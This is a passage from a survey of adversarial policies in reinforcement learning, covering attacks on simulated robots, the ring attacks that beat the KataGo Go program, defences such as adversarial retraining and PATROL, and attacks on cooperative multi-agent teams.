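2. A separate network, trained by reinforcement learning, looks for critical states. These are the few moments at which replacing the victim's action with a random one would do the most damage. In those states the attacker earns a bonus for causing a large change in the victim's action through a small change in what the victim observes.

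The language model does not help choose the critical moments. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Task | Method of Gleave and colleagues | Method of Guo and colleagues | Reward written by GPT-4o | With critical states added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | 37% | 51% | 60% | 65% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Kick and Defend | 68% | 80% | 87% | 91% |
| Highway, merging | 33% | 38% | 53% | 60% |
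| Highway, leaving | 28% | 41% | 51% | 55% |
| Highway, another car cutting in | 27% | 33% | 51% | 54% |

The written rewards account for most of the improvement over Guo and colleagues' method, especially in the driving tasks, while the critical states add between 3 and 7 points. The selector does find moments that matter, since the victim in You Shall Not Pass failed 52% of the time when left alone, 57% when forced to act randomly at arbitrary moments, and 79% when forced to act randomly in the critical states. Jiang and colleagues call the attack black-box, but their attacker can see everything the victim observes, which is more than most real opponents could see.

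### Training the victim against its attacker

The obvious defence is to unfreeze the victim and train it against the attacker. Gleave and colleagues did this in You Shall Not Pass, and the attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. However, a victim trained only against the attacker lost its ability to deal with an ordinary blocker. A second victim, trained against the attacker in half its games and an ordinary blocker in the other half, did better, but the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games against it, up from 48% before retraining.

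Then they froze the retrained runners and trained new attackers from scratch. The new attackers won at least as often as the first one had, and also beat the original runner.

The retrained runner lost just as often to the new attackers, but they used a different method. They lay flat on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the first attacker had never touched it. Gleave sees this as a sign that the retrained runner was meaningfully more robust, because confusing it no longer worked. That may be right, and tripping is at least a recognisable way to block a runner.

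Retraining can look more effective than it is if nobody trains a new attacker against the retrained victim. Guo and colleagues retrained victims in five games on a mixture of hostile and normal play. Their StarCraft II victim then won or drew 89% of its games against the attacker it had trained with, while a victim retrained against the older, weaker kind of attacker won or drew only 4% against the new one. Guo and colleagues conclude that victims should be trained against the strongest attacker available. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) similarly reports that retraining against its own stronger attackers protected victims from several other kinds. However, Czempin and Gleave point out that Guo and colleagues did not train a fresh attacker against the hardened victims, which is the test that the original defence failed.

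Czempin and Gleave broadened the defence by training the victim against a population of opponents. In Laser Tag, with populations of 20 to 80, new attackers needed more steps before they started winning, and larger populations generally gave more protection. In Simple Push, attackers no longer did better than ordinary opponents, and training against more than two opponents brought no significant improvement. The defence delays attackers but does not rule out a successful attack, and training with n opponents takes n + 1 times as much computation as self-play.

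Existing training methods, including more recent ones, still struggle to learn a strategy that can't be exploited, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In its test on the fighting game Street Fighter, a PPO attacker trained against frozen policies until it stopped improving. Policies from methods that use many opponents were mostly harder to exploit than one trained on the single-player game.

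### Recognising an attack

A victim that can detect attacks might not need to withstand all of them. *Know Your Enemy* (2023) tested whether a classifier could recognise an adversarial opponent from the victim's observations alone. Standard classifiers were right at most about 71% of the time from a single time step, but accuracy rose to about 98% with a sequence of observations, even during the game. Classifying the victim's internal activity worked about as well. Reacting to these warnings raised the victim's overall win rate against adversarial opponents by about 17%, so recognising an attack was much easier than responding to it effectively.

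An accuracy of 98% is also less impressive when attacks are rare. Suppose one opponent in 1,000 is an attacker, and the classifier is wrong 2% of the time about both attackers and ordinary opponents. It would raise about 20 false alarms for every real attack. If the victim responds to an alarm by ignoring its opponent, as the blinded runner did, each false alarm makes it play worse against an ordinary opponent.

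Attackers can also make themselves harder to recognise. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, studied an attacker that has only partial control of the opposing agent. At each time step the agent follows the attacker's policy with probability ε and its normal policy otherwise:

π_α = (1 − ε) · π_normal + ε · π_attack

In simulated robot sumo, an attack with partial control (ε = 0.2) changed the victim's observations much less than an attack with full control and the same win rate. An attacker can therefore choose a low ε to avoid being noticed.

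Liu and colleagues also prove that an attacker with limited control can do only limited harm. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the victim's total reward can change by at most 2ε / (1 − γ)². This is reassuring in short games, but with γ = 0.99 the bound is 20,000ε, while the largest possible total is 100. The bound is then useful only if ε is below 0.005.

### Defences with a proof

Repeated retraining fails even in simple games. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the victim wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If the victim plays heads 70% of the time, the attacker's best reply is always tails, and the victim loses 0.4 per game on average. Retraining the victim fully against this attacker teaches it to play tails every time. The next attacker then plays heads every time, and the victim loses 1 per game. This cycle can continue forever because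 full retraining moves the victim past the only safe policy, which is to play heads half the time.

Liu and colleagues fix this by making the two sides learn at different speeds. The attacker finds its best reply to the victim, the victim takes one small step against it, and the process repeats. In the coin game, a victim that starts at 70% heads and moves 10 percentage points at a time reaches 50% in two steps, and its average loss falls from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0. Since finding the best reply each time takes a lot of computation, a second version of the algorithm instead gives the attacker a much higher learning rate than the victim.

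The quantity they want to minimise is the victim's exploitability, the negative of its result against the worst possible attacker:

Expl(π_ν) = −min over π_attack of V(π_ν, (1 − ε) · π_normal + ε · π_attack)

The victim's average exploitability over training provably comes within any chosen margin δ of the lowest achievable value. For the first version of the algorithm, the number of rounds needed grows as 1/δ², so halving the margin takes four times as many rounds.

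The proof applies to policies stored as a table, with a separate probability for every action in every state. The number of rounds also grows with the number of states, and a robot with continuously moving joints has infinitely many states, so the evidence for such robots is experimental. In robot sumo, PPO attackers won less often against victims trained this way than against victims trained by self-play or two other common methods.

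*PATROL*, a method that Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, presented two years after their attack paper, aims directly at a Nash equilibrium. If π₁\* and π₂\* are the two players' equilibrium policies and V₁ is the first player's result, then for all other policies π₁ and π₂

V₁(π₁, π₂\*) ≤ V₁(π₁\*, π₂\*) ≤ V₁(π₁\*, π₂)

The right-hand side means that no opponent can push the first player's result below the equilibrium value. To find such a pair, PATROL keeps several policies for each side and, in every round, trains each one against whichever opposing policy currently does best against it. Guo and colleagues prove that this training converges to an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side can gain more than a small amount by changing its own policy. That amount shrinks as training collects more games.

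In seven small games with known equilibria, including matching pennies, PATROL found the equilibrium every time, while self-play and its variants often missed it. PATROL was then tested on six complex games, including StarCraft II and the four robot games. As the theory predicts, attackers trained by Gleave and colleagues' method and by Wu and colleagues' method won less often, on average, than the opponent that had trained alongside the victim. In Sumo Ants, where attacks were weak anyway, PATROL was not clearly better than self-play.

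A victim at equilibrium can still lose most of its games, because the game itself limits the win rate that can be guaranteed. In You Shall Not Pass, one side's PATROL policy won 24% of games against its own training partner, so its guaranteed win rate could be no higher than that. The convergence proof also sets no limit on how long training might take. Liu and colleagues note that finding even a local equilibrium is computationally hard in general for games of this kind, so a PATROL policy trained for a realistic time may still have weaknesses.

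The guarantee covers games in which two players move at the same time. Guo and colleagues say it does not carry over to turn-based games such as Go, and they leave games between teams to future work. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) studies the same kind of attack in Go.

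## Natural adversarial examples against superhuman Go programs

The simulated robots that lost to adversarial policies were not especially good at their games, so a more skilled victim might not have this weakness. Go is a good test because the best Go programs are far stronger than any human. They reached that level through self-play, where every opponent was trying to win. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

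### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19 × 19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points touching a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures all of it. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and whoever holds more of the board wins.

KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes a board position and gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses the network to read ahead. Each step of the search, called a visit, follows a line of moves from the current position and adds one new position at the end, which the network evaluates. Along the way the search picks the move c with the highest value of

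V(c) + k · P(c) · √N / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average evaluation of the positions already searched beyond c, P(c) is the network's probability for c, n(c) is the number of visits to c, N is the total number of visits to all moves from this position, and k is a constant. (On the opponent's turns, the search favours low evaluations.) The second term steers visits towards moves with a high P(c) and few visits so far. KataGo then usually plays the move with the most visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays at the level of a weak professional with a single visit, when it uses the network alone, and is superhuman beyond about 128 visits.

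### Training against a frozen Go program

The attacker had grey-box access to KataGo's network. Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained the attacker on games against it, a procedure they call victim-play. The attacker learned only from its own turns, rather than from both sides' turns as in self-play, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

The attacker also searches, using 600 visits per move, but it needs a modified search. An ordinary Go program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy of itself. On KataGo's turns, the attacker's search instead draws a move from KataGo's network. This ignores KataGo's own search and so underestimates its strength. A more accurate version runs KataGo's whole search inside the attacker's, but that multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

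The attacker's network started with random weights and would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength, so Wang and colleagues used a curriculum. The attacker first played early versions of KataGo, which its developers had published, and moved on to a later version whenever it was winning more than half its games. Once it could beat the newest version playing without search, they raised KataGo's search budget step by step, up to 131,072 visits.

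### Winning by passing

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner and left a few stones scattered across the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. Human players would agree that the scattered stones were doomed and remove them before counting. The computer rules used in these games have no such step, so territory with enemy stones still in it doesn't count. KataGo could have captured the stones, but it passed. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game with the attacker ahead on points.

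In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its network predicted a win by about 135 points on average, although it was one move from losing by about 86.

KataGo had trained under these rules more often than under any others, although the win looks like a technicality. Some people suspected that KataGo was only following human etiquette, but the settings that make it do so were switched off. The attack stopped working once KataGo searched with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues also wrote a patch that forbids KataGo to pass while it has a legal move outside its own secure territory, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. Passing is sometimes the right move, so the patch created a small weakness, and another attacker learned to set up positions where the patched program had to ruin its own game.

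### The ring

Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the patched program. The new attacker, which they call the cyclic adversary, found something much more serious:

1. The attacker builds a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it. The surrounding stones join up into a ring.
2. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker slowly surrounds the ring from the outside.
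3. The attacker fills the ring's last liberties and captures all of it, which decides the game.

KataGo can usually escape by capturing the small group inside the ring in time. In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring until move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

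This is a clear natural adversarial example, because a better policy would have won from the same position. The position can also arise in real play, since KataGo builds the ring itself.

The table shows how often the cyclic adversary won as KataGo searched more.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Attacker's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,048 |
| Patched | 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
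| Unpatched | 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Either way, ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, so search is not a practical defense.

Deeper search does help KataGo, though. The team's expert took ten positions where KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But those games came from a partly trained attacker. After the attacker trained more against deeper search, its captures came longer after KataGo's decisive mistake, an average of 8.4 moves against KataGo with ten million visits, compared with 6.4 against a low-search KataGo. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits,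 it still chose a losing move when given a billion.

### What the attack cost and where else it worked

Training the cyclic adversary took as much computing as one V100 graphics processor does in 2,223 days. That is about 14% of what Wang and colleagues estimate was used to train KataGo, or 10% by a later estimate. Training the passing attacker took only 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. A version of the cyclic adversary trained with about half as much computing as the final one won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

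Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the best humans almost never beat such programs, and the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than those of its actual opponent.

People were better at carrying the trick over. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even beat it after giving it nine handicap stones, which are free stones placed on the board at the start. A professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received two extra stones when he won a match against KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026),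 from the Chinese news site 观察者网, describes the deciding game as a quiet contest over territory, so the match was probably a test of ordinary strength and not another use of the ring.

An attacker therefore doesn't always need a copy of the target. They can find the weakness in a public program, learn it, and use it against a private one. Other players have since used rings to beat several more programs, including the closed-source FineArt.

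### A circle of wins

The cyclic adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it. Wang and colleagues put it on a public server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about the level of a novice. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it.

Results that form a circle like this are non-transitive. In a transitive game, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C, and a single rating can describe each player. The Elo system used for Go and chess depends on this. It converts a win rate w into a rating gap of 400 · log₁₀(w / (1 − w)). The attacker's 97.3% win rate would put it about 620 points above KataGo at 4,096 visits, whose estimated rating is about 5,120. The strongest human in history peaked at about 3,880. The attacker loses to beginners, even though these ratings predict that it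 would lose to the strongest human only about once in 47,000 games.

Non-transitivity is also evidence that this was an attack, since an opponent that was simply better at Go would beat amateurs too.

The attacker's win rate also gives a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, measured here relative to the value of the game. White receives 6.5 points for moving second, so there are no draws, and with perfect play one colour would always win. Two perfect players who alternate colours would therefore each win half their games, which makes the value 0.5. If W(α, π) is the share of games that attacker α wins against policy π, then

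Expl(π) = max over α of W(α, π) − 0.5

A superhuman Go program can be almost as exploitable as possible. The cyclic adversary shows that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 0.973 − 0.5 = 0.473, out of a maximum of 0.5. At ten million visits, it is at least 0.22. The true values may be higher, because a better attacker may exist.

### Why self-play missed the ring

KataGo learns from games against copies of itself, and rings are rare in those games. A copy that misjudges rings has no reason to steer the game towards one, so its opponent is never penalized for making the same mistake. Researchers had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, which would have made this less of a concern for a program as strong as KataGo.

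David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network miscounts the liberties of groups that form a ring. To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to count its liberties, and it may do this by passing information from each stone to the next. This gives the right count for a chain of stones with two ends. On a ring, the information can return to where it started, and the network has no way to exclude liberties it has already counted, so it might count six or nine liberties on a ring that has three. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, Wu estimated that this shortcut would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would put little pressure on the network to learn anything better. He was more than 70% confident that something like this was going on.

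Some evidence from inside the network suggests that the ring matters. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, which completed or broke a ring but barely affected the state of the game. KataGo's evaluations of the two positions differed greatly, as did the responses of a few channels late in the network. Later training on ring positions altered the same channels.

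KataGo did not become steadily less vulnerable as it became more skilled. The cyclic adversary beat a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but did badly against a much earlier and weaker one. The team's expert thinks a beginner's habit of making unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead protected the early version. Without search or the patch, the quarter-trained version also lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random, but the final version did not.

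### Three defences

KataGo's developers had not designed it to withstand this kind of attack, so perhaps a deliberate effort would fix the weakness. It is easy to describe, and a novice can learn to avoid it in minutes. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: starting some training games from ring positions, repeating rounds of attack and defence, and using a different kind of network. They trained new attackers against each defended program. The table gives their results, with an earlier result from Wang and colleagues in the top row.

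| Program under attack | Method of attack | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 47% at 4,096 visits | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift (no ring) | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
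| After nine rounds of defence | Ring, by the ninth attacker | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Ring, with many stones left open to capture | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Ring, after passing in the opening moves | 91% at 512 visits, 5% at 4,096 | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

The shares in the last column include the training of any earlier attacker that the new one was built from.

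#### Seeded training positions

In December 2022 David Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings on the board. That share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as players found more kinds of ring. This training stopped the original attacker, which lost all 400 of its games against the May 2023 network when KataGo used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and its win rate recovered to the 47% in the table. Its win rate against the older KataGo fell from 97% to 56%, which suggests its new skill was partly specific to the new network.

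They guessed from the trend that winning 90% of games against the May 2023 network would take about 10,000 GPU-days, which would have made the defence look fairly promising. But Tseng and colleagues later needed only 293 extra GPU-days to train the same attacker to win 75% of games against the May 2024 network, which had received almost five times as much seeded training.

In the gift attack, the attacker arranges the stones so that KataGo needlessly gives up two of its own, apparently expecting to capture one in return. Go forbids a move that recreates an earlier board position, and here the rule blocks the recapture, which saves a group the attacker would otherwise have lost. KataGo's network receives an input that marks such forbidden moves, but it still makes the mistake. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 post about the defences, Wu reports that the network's predictions in these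 positions don't change when the rule changes. Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralises from ordinary games, where the shape turns up but the rule almost never matters. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so more search fixes it much more easily than it fixes the weakness to rings.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attackers to KataGo's training. By May the gift attacker's win rate had dropped from 91% to zero at 512 visits, and the ring attacker's from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. But the attacker with the larger ring then beat the May network. Pelrine found the larger ring easy to imitate and beat the December 2023 network with it on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

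#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues next tried to train KataGo against new attacks until there were none left to find. In each round, they trained KataGo until its results against the latest attacker stopped improving. KataGo played 18% of its training games against that attacker and the rest against itself. They then froze KataGo and trained the attacker against it. They repeated this nine times.

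Each defended version quickly learned to beat the attacker it was training against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also beat the attackers from earlier rounds. But the ninth attacker, which no version of KataGo had trained against, won 42% of its games against the final version at 65,536 visits. This attacker made a small, neat ring. Human players would see little difference between this ring and the others, and would defend against it in the same way.

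The two attackers that had no access to the intermediate versions did much worse when the program had 4,096 visits. That may reflect real progress in defending the program, or those attackers may have settled on a poor strategy. Training attackers is unpredictable, since the original cyclic adversary improved little for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly got better.

Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, while training KataGo to defend against them took 282. Defending against one known attack therefore takes relatively little compute, but a defender who wants to cover all the attacks has to find them first, which takes much more. The final program was also slightly weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games against the original KataGo.

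#### A different kind of network

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all use convolutional networks, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. If Wu's theory is right, this design could be part of the problem. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, whose layers can relate any part of the board directly to any other. The program learned entirely from its own games, and at 65,536 visits it won two of three games against professionals.

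The original cyclic adversary, which had never played against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. That further training alone used 409 GPU-days, a large amount compared with the 563 used to train the transformer. The weakness did not appear to shrink as the transformer trained, and stronger versions were more vulnerable to the original adversary.

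The researchers also built a ring on an 11 × 11 board, in a position that Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. So convolutional networks are not the sole cause of the error, although a deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause, because the program's only opponent is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way.

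### How many rings are there?

Nearly all these attackers used rings, so it is puzzling that training on rings didn't solve the problem. Wu's comment on *Beyond the Board* suggests that rings vary too much. A ring can be large or small, solid or loosely connected, with or without a protected empty space inside. The group inside can be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may be in a race with another group outside, with any number of liberties on each side. These features combine into an enormous number of situations, many of which need different play. Ordinary fights between groups are just as varied, but self-play produces plenty of them, and what KataGo learns from them apparently doesn't carry over well to rings.

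Wu expects any one attacker to find one or two of these flaws more or less by chance and then stick with them, because it has no reason to look for others once it is winning. This fits what happened in the nine rounds. It also means that one can infer little about how many attacks remain from the number a program has survived.

Tseng and colleagues suggest three defenses, which they did not test: finding attacks faster so that a program can train on many more of them, using training methods that search for a wider range of strategies, or letting the program keep learning while it is under attack. They found that their attacks stop working on the smallest boards, where KataGo plays almost perfectly. This is expected in theory, but a full-sized board is far too complex for perfect play.

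The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024, and there seems to be no published attack on a later one. KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks that same month, but Tseng and colleagues left them out because their software would have needed changes to run them. The evidence is about two and a half years old, and current versions of KataGo may well beat every attacker described here. However, the versions from 2023 and 2024 had also learned to beat the attackers known at the time, and each lost to a new attacker.

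## Natural adversarial examples inside and around teams

The Go programs and most of the simulated robots each faced one opponent alone. An attacker has more ways to disrupt a team, because each member has learned to respond to its teammates' usual behaviour. Suppose four soldiers in a simulated battle have learned to advance when the soldier next to them advances. If an attacker causes one to wander off, its neighbour may follow, which changes what the other two see. Every soldier's observations are still accurate, and the attacker has directly influenced only one of them.

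Teams can also fail to coordinate when every member is honest. Agents that share a reward should roughly agree on how well an episode will go. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) describes a search for starting positions where their predictions differ widely, such as one where one agent's network predicts a total reward of 100 and another's predicts 20. In most of the tests, these positions led to more low-scoring episodes than positions found by random testing or a genetic search. A low score doesn't prove that coordination was the problem, since one agent may have played badly, but these positions would still be a sensible place for an attacker to start.

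### Do better ways of cooperating add weak spots?

If teams are vulnerable because their members rely on each other, methods that improve cooperation might make them more vulnerable. Fujimoto and Pedersen (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI*, a working draft, argue this for three methods:

- Public beliefs are a shared estimate of each agent's private information, which the agents work out from what everyone can see. An attacker who can't alter anyone's observations might still be able to corrupt this estimate.
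- Mean-field learning is for large groups. Each agent keeps track of the average observation or action of the group instead of every individual. If n out of N agents each shift their value by δ, the average shifts by nδ/N, so many changes that are too small to notice could together bias what everyone learns.
- Sequential social dilemmas are games where everyone does better if all cooperate, but each agent is tempted to defect or afraid of being the only one who cooperates. An attacker could make the others appear to defect more often, so that each agent defects too.

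Fujimoto and Pedersen tested only the first method. In their game, two players each receive one of 12 items, send each other one signal, and then privately request a trade. They score 1 if both request the trade that swaps the items they hold, and 0 otherwise. Normal pairs had nearly always found the best policy after 1,000 training episodes. Pairs did not settle on it when the attacker used the fast gradient sign method to alter their beliefs during training.

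This is weak evidence for the argument. The beliefs are probabilities, and even the smallest attack could change each of them by 0.3, which is a large change. The attacker also needed access to the network, so this was an engineered attack. And without a comparison to teams that don't use public beliefs, we can't tell whether the method made the players more vulnerable. Attacks carried out through actions within the game provide better evidence about teams.

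### A hostile member

*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo et al., 2023) studies an attacker that controls one member of a trained team while the other members no longer learn. The attacker can't choose which member it controls, alter what the others observe, or look inside their networks. It sees the full state of the game while it trains, but afterwards it sees only its own agent's observations.

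At each step, the attacker receives the reward

r_AMI = r + λ · I

Here r is an ordinary reward for harming the team, I measures the attacker's influence on its teammates, and λ sets the weight of I. To estimate I, a separate network learns to predict each teammate's next action from the game state and everyone's current actions.

An obvious measure of influence is mutual information, which is how much the attacker's action reduces uncertainty about a teammate's next action:

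H(next action | state, teammates' actions) − H(next action | state, teammates' actions, attacker's action)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The attacker can make the second term small by adapting its own actions to what its teammates were going to do anyway, which gives it a high score without changing their behaviour. In tests, attackers rewarded for mutual information often did worse than attackers with no influence bonus.

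Li and colleagues therefore drop the second term. The first term on its own would reward making teammates unpredictable, which isn't necessarily the worst thing that can happen to a team. So they replace it with a target. A second learning agent, which they call an oracle, picks a harmful action for each teammate by trial and error, and the attacker earns more when its teammates become likelier to take those actions. In games with a fixed list of actions, the measure is

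I = −Σ |p(b) − target(b)|, summed over all teammates and all their actions b

where p(b) is the predicted probability of action b, averaged over the actions the attacker might take.

For example, suppose a teammate would attack with probability 0.6, wait with probability 0.3 and retreat with probability 0.1, and the oracle's target action is to retreat. Then I = −(0.6 + 0.3 + 0.9) = −1.8. If the attacker moves in a way that changes the probabilities to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, I rises to −0.8.

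Li and colleagues compared this attack with four others, including the methods of Gleave and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues, on 12 simulated tasks. Six were StarCraft II battles. In the other six, several agents each controlled some of one robot's joints and tried to make it move quickly. This attack did best in 10 tasks. In a battle of ten soldiers against eleven, the attacker's teammates split into two groups that reached the enemy at different times. They spread their fire instead of concentrating on one enemy at a time, and the attacker then walked up to the enemy and died.

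The attack was also tested on ten small wheeled robots that had learned in simulation to gather in one place. Over ten runs, it earned an average reward 5.43 higher than the best alternative attack. This reward grows with the distances between the robots, including the attacker, so an attacker can increase it just by driving away. The other attackers did that, while the remaining robots gathered as usual. The new attacker misled only one of the other nine robots into leaving the group and joining it.

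### A rival team that sees only part of the game

*SUB PLAY* studies attacks by an opposing team. The victims are two or three predators that have learned to catch faster prey, and the attacker controls one to four prey. The predators see everything, but the prey may not see all the predators.

A single policy has trouble when the number of visible predators changes, because the best move when three are visible may be a poor one when none are. The attack therefore splits the game by the number of visible predators. With three predators there are four cases, and each prey learns a separate policy for each case and switches between them during play.

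Some cases are rare, which makes their policies hard to train. In one setup, the prey saw all three predators 65% of the time and none only 4% of the time. The attack therefore shares experience between cases, giving more to the policies for rare cases and drawing mostly on similar cases, such as seeing one predator instead of none.

The score combines how often the predators caught the prey and how often they collided with it. The baseline is the predators' score against simple prey that move at a fixed speed and change direction only after a collision. The last column compares the fall in the score with the fall caused by an ordinary adversarial policy, which doesn't split the game.

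| What the prey cannot see | Predators' score, as a share of the baseline | How much larger the fall was than with an ordinary adversarial policy |
|---|---|---|
| Predators hidden at random | 52% | 32% |
| Predators beyond a set distance | 56% | 27% |
| Predators inside a forest | 59% | 50% |

Training the prey took about 2.4% as long as training the predators.

It is less clear that the prey misled anyone. They typically fled to the edges of the map at top speed and dodged any predator that came close, which seems like good play. In one setup, the predators caught prey that could not see them, and so could not react to them, in 64% of episodes, about the same as the 63% for prey that could see everything.

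However, the prey's strategy does seem to target these particular predators. In another setup, the trained predators caught the simple prey in 90% of episodes and the attacker's prey in 58%. Simple hand-written predators caught the attacker's prey slightly more often than the simple prey, in 31% of episodes compared with 26%, so running for the edge is not a better strategy against everyone. But the hand-written predators caught few prey of either kind, so this doesn't show that a better team would have caught the attacker's prey. We would need to know that to call these situations natural adversarial examples.

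### A bystander

Peng and colleagues trained attackers that belonged to neither side in their driving tasks. The same approach works in StarCraft II, where the victims fight an army controlled by the game and the attackers are neutral units that do not directly damage the victims.

The network that estimates the attackers' reward learns only from the final outcome, so training adjusts its estimates for an episode until they add up to a total based on that outcome. Attackers using these estimates lowered the win rate of an eight-soldier team by 80 points on average, compared with 20 points with a conventional reward.

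| Task | Victims' success without the attack | Victims' success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| One large walking machine against 30 small creatures | 100% | 10% |
| Eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed team of ten against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Three cars on a highway | 100% | 12% |
| One car at an intersection | 72% | 28% |

These are some of the largest effects in any of the team experiments. The StarCraft victims had trained among neutral units that moved at random, so the presence of unfamiliar units alone probably doesn't explain the effect in that game. The driving results are harder to interpret because three of the eight cars on the highway were hostile, and that many could presumably delay even an excellent driver.

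### Misled, or just a member short?

Peng and colleagues also raise an objection to the attack by Li and colleagues. When an attacker takes over a team member, the team may fail simply because it has lost an ally. They report that making one member act at random could severely increase a team's failure rate, but they give no figures.

Running the same frozen team with a normal member, a random member and an adversarial member separates the effect of losing a useful teammate from the additional harm an attacker does. Suppose the team wins 95% of its games with the normal member, 40% with the random one and 10% with the adversarial one. Then 55 points of the 85-point fall come from replacing a useful member with a useless one, and the other 30 come from the additional harm.

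Even this wouldn't prove that the attacker was misleading its teammates, because it might cause those 30 points of harm by physically obstructing them. A random member might also confuse its teammates by accident. Adding the blinding test that Gleave and colleagues used on the runner would help. If the team does better when it can't see the attacker, the attacker was misleading it.

In their paper on Adversarial Minority Influence, Li and colleagues report no test with a team member that acts at random, so the harm might come partly from losing a member. Their comparisons address part of this objection. Every attack they tested took a member away from the team, so the loss can't explain why one attack did better than the others. But it could account for much of the total harm, especially in the robots with several controllers, where a joint under the attacker's control can slow the whole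 body by pushing the wrong way. The objection doesn't apply to the rival team or the bystanders, because neither takes anyone away from the victims.

Largely the same group ran all three conditions in another paper, *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023). They were testing a defence, so they did not use the conditions to separate the two explanations, but one of their tasks helps to do so. In it, four soldiers fight three enemies, so if one soldier turns hostile, the other three still have an even fight. A team trained with the new defence came close to the maximum score with a hostile member, so losing a soldier did not make failure inevitable. Teams trained in other ways did much worse.

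Some of the failures look like the result of misleading behaviour. In one game, the hostile soldier walked down the map and two teammates followed it, leaving the last teammate to face three enemies. In another, the hostile soldier moved forward as if to shield two wounded teammates. The two fell back, and the enemy immediately killed a third soldier, who was badly wounded.

Other teams fought badly because their members had never learned to concentrate their fire or to retreat out of range when wounded. A team of four can perhaps manage without these skills against three enemies. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

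### Preparing a team for hostile members

Retraining a finished team against its attackers can make it play worse when it isn't under attack. When Peng and colleagues did this in one StarCraft II task, the team's win rate under attack rose from 0% to 80%, but its win rate without an attack fell from 95% to 35%. They also tried PATROL, the equilibrium-based defence for two-player games, in the one-against-one soldier battle. The defended soldier won 82% of the time under attack, but only 38% after the researchers changed the number of attackers and retrained them.

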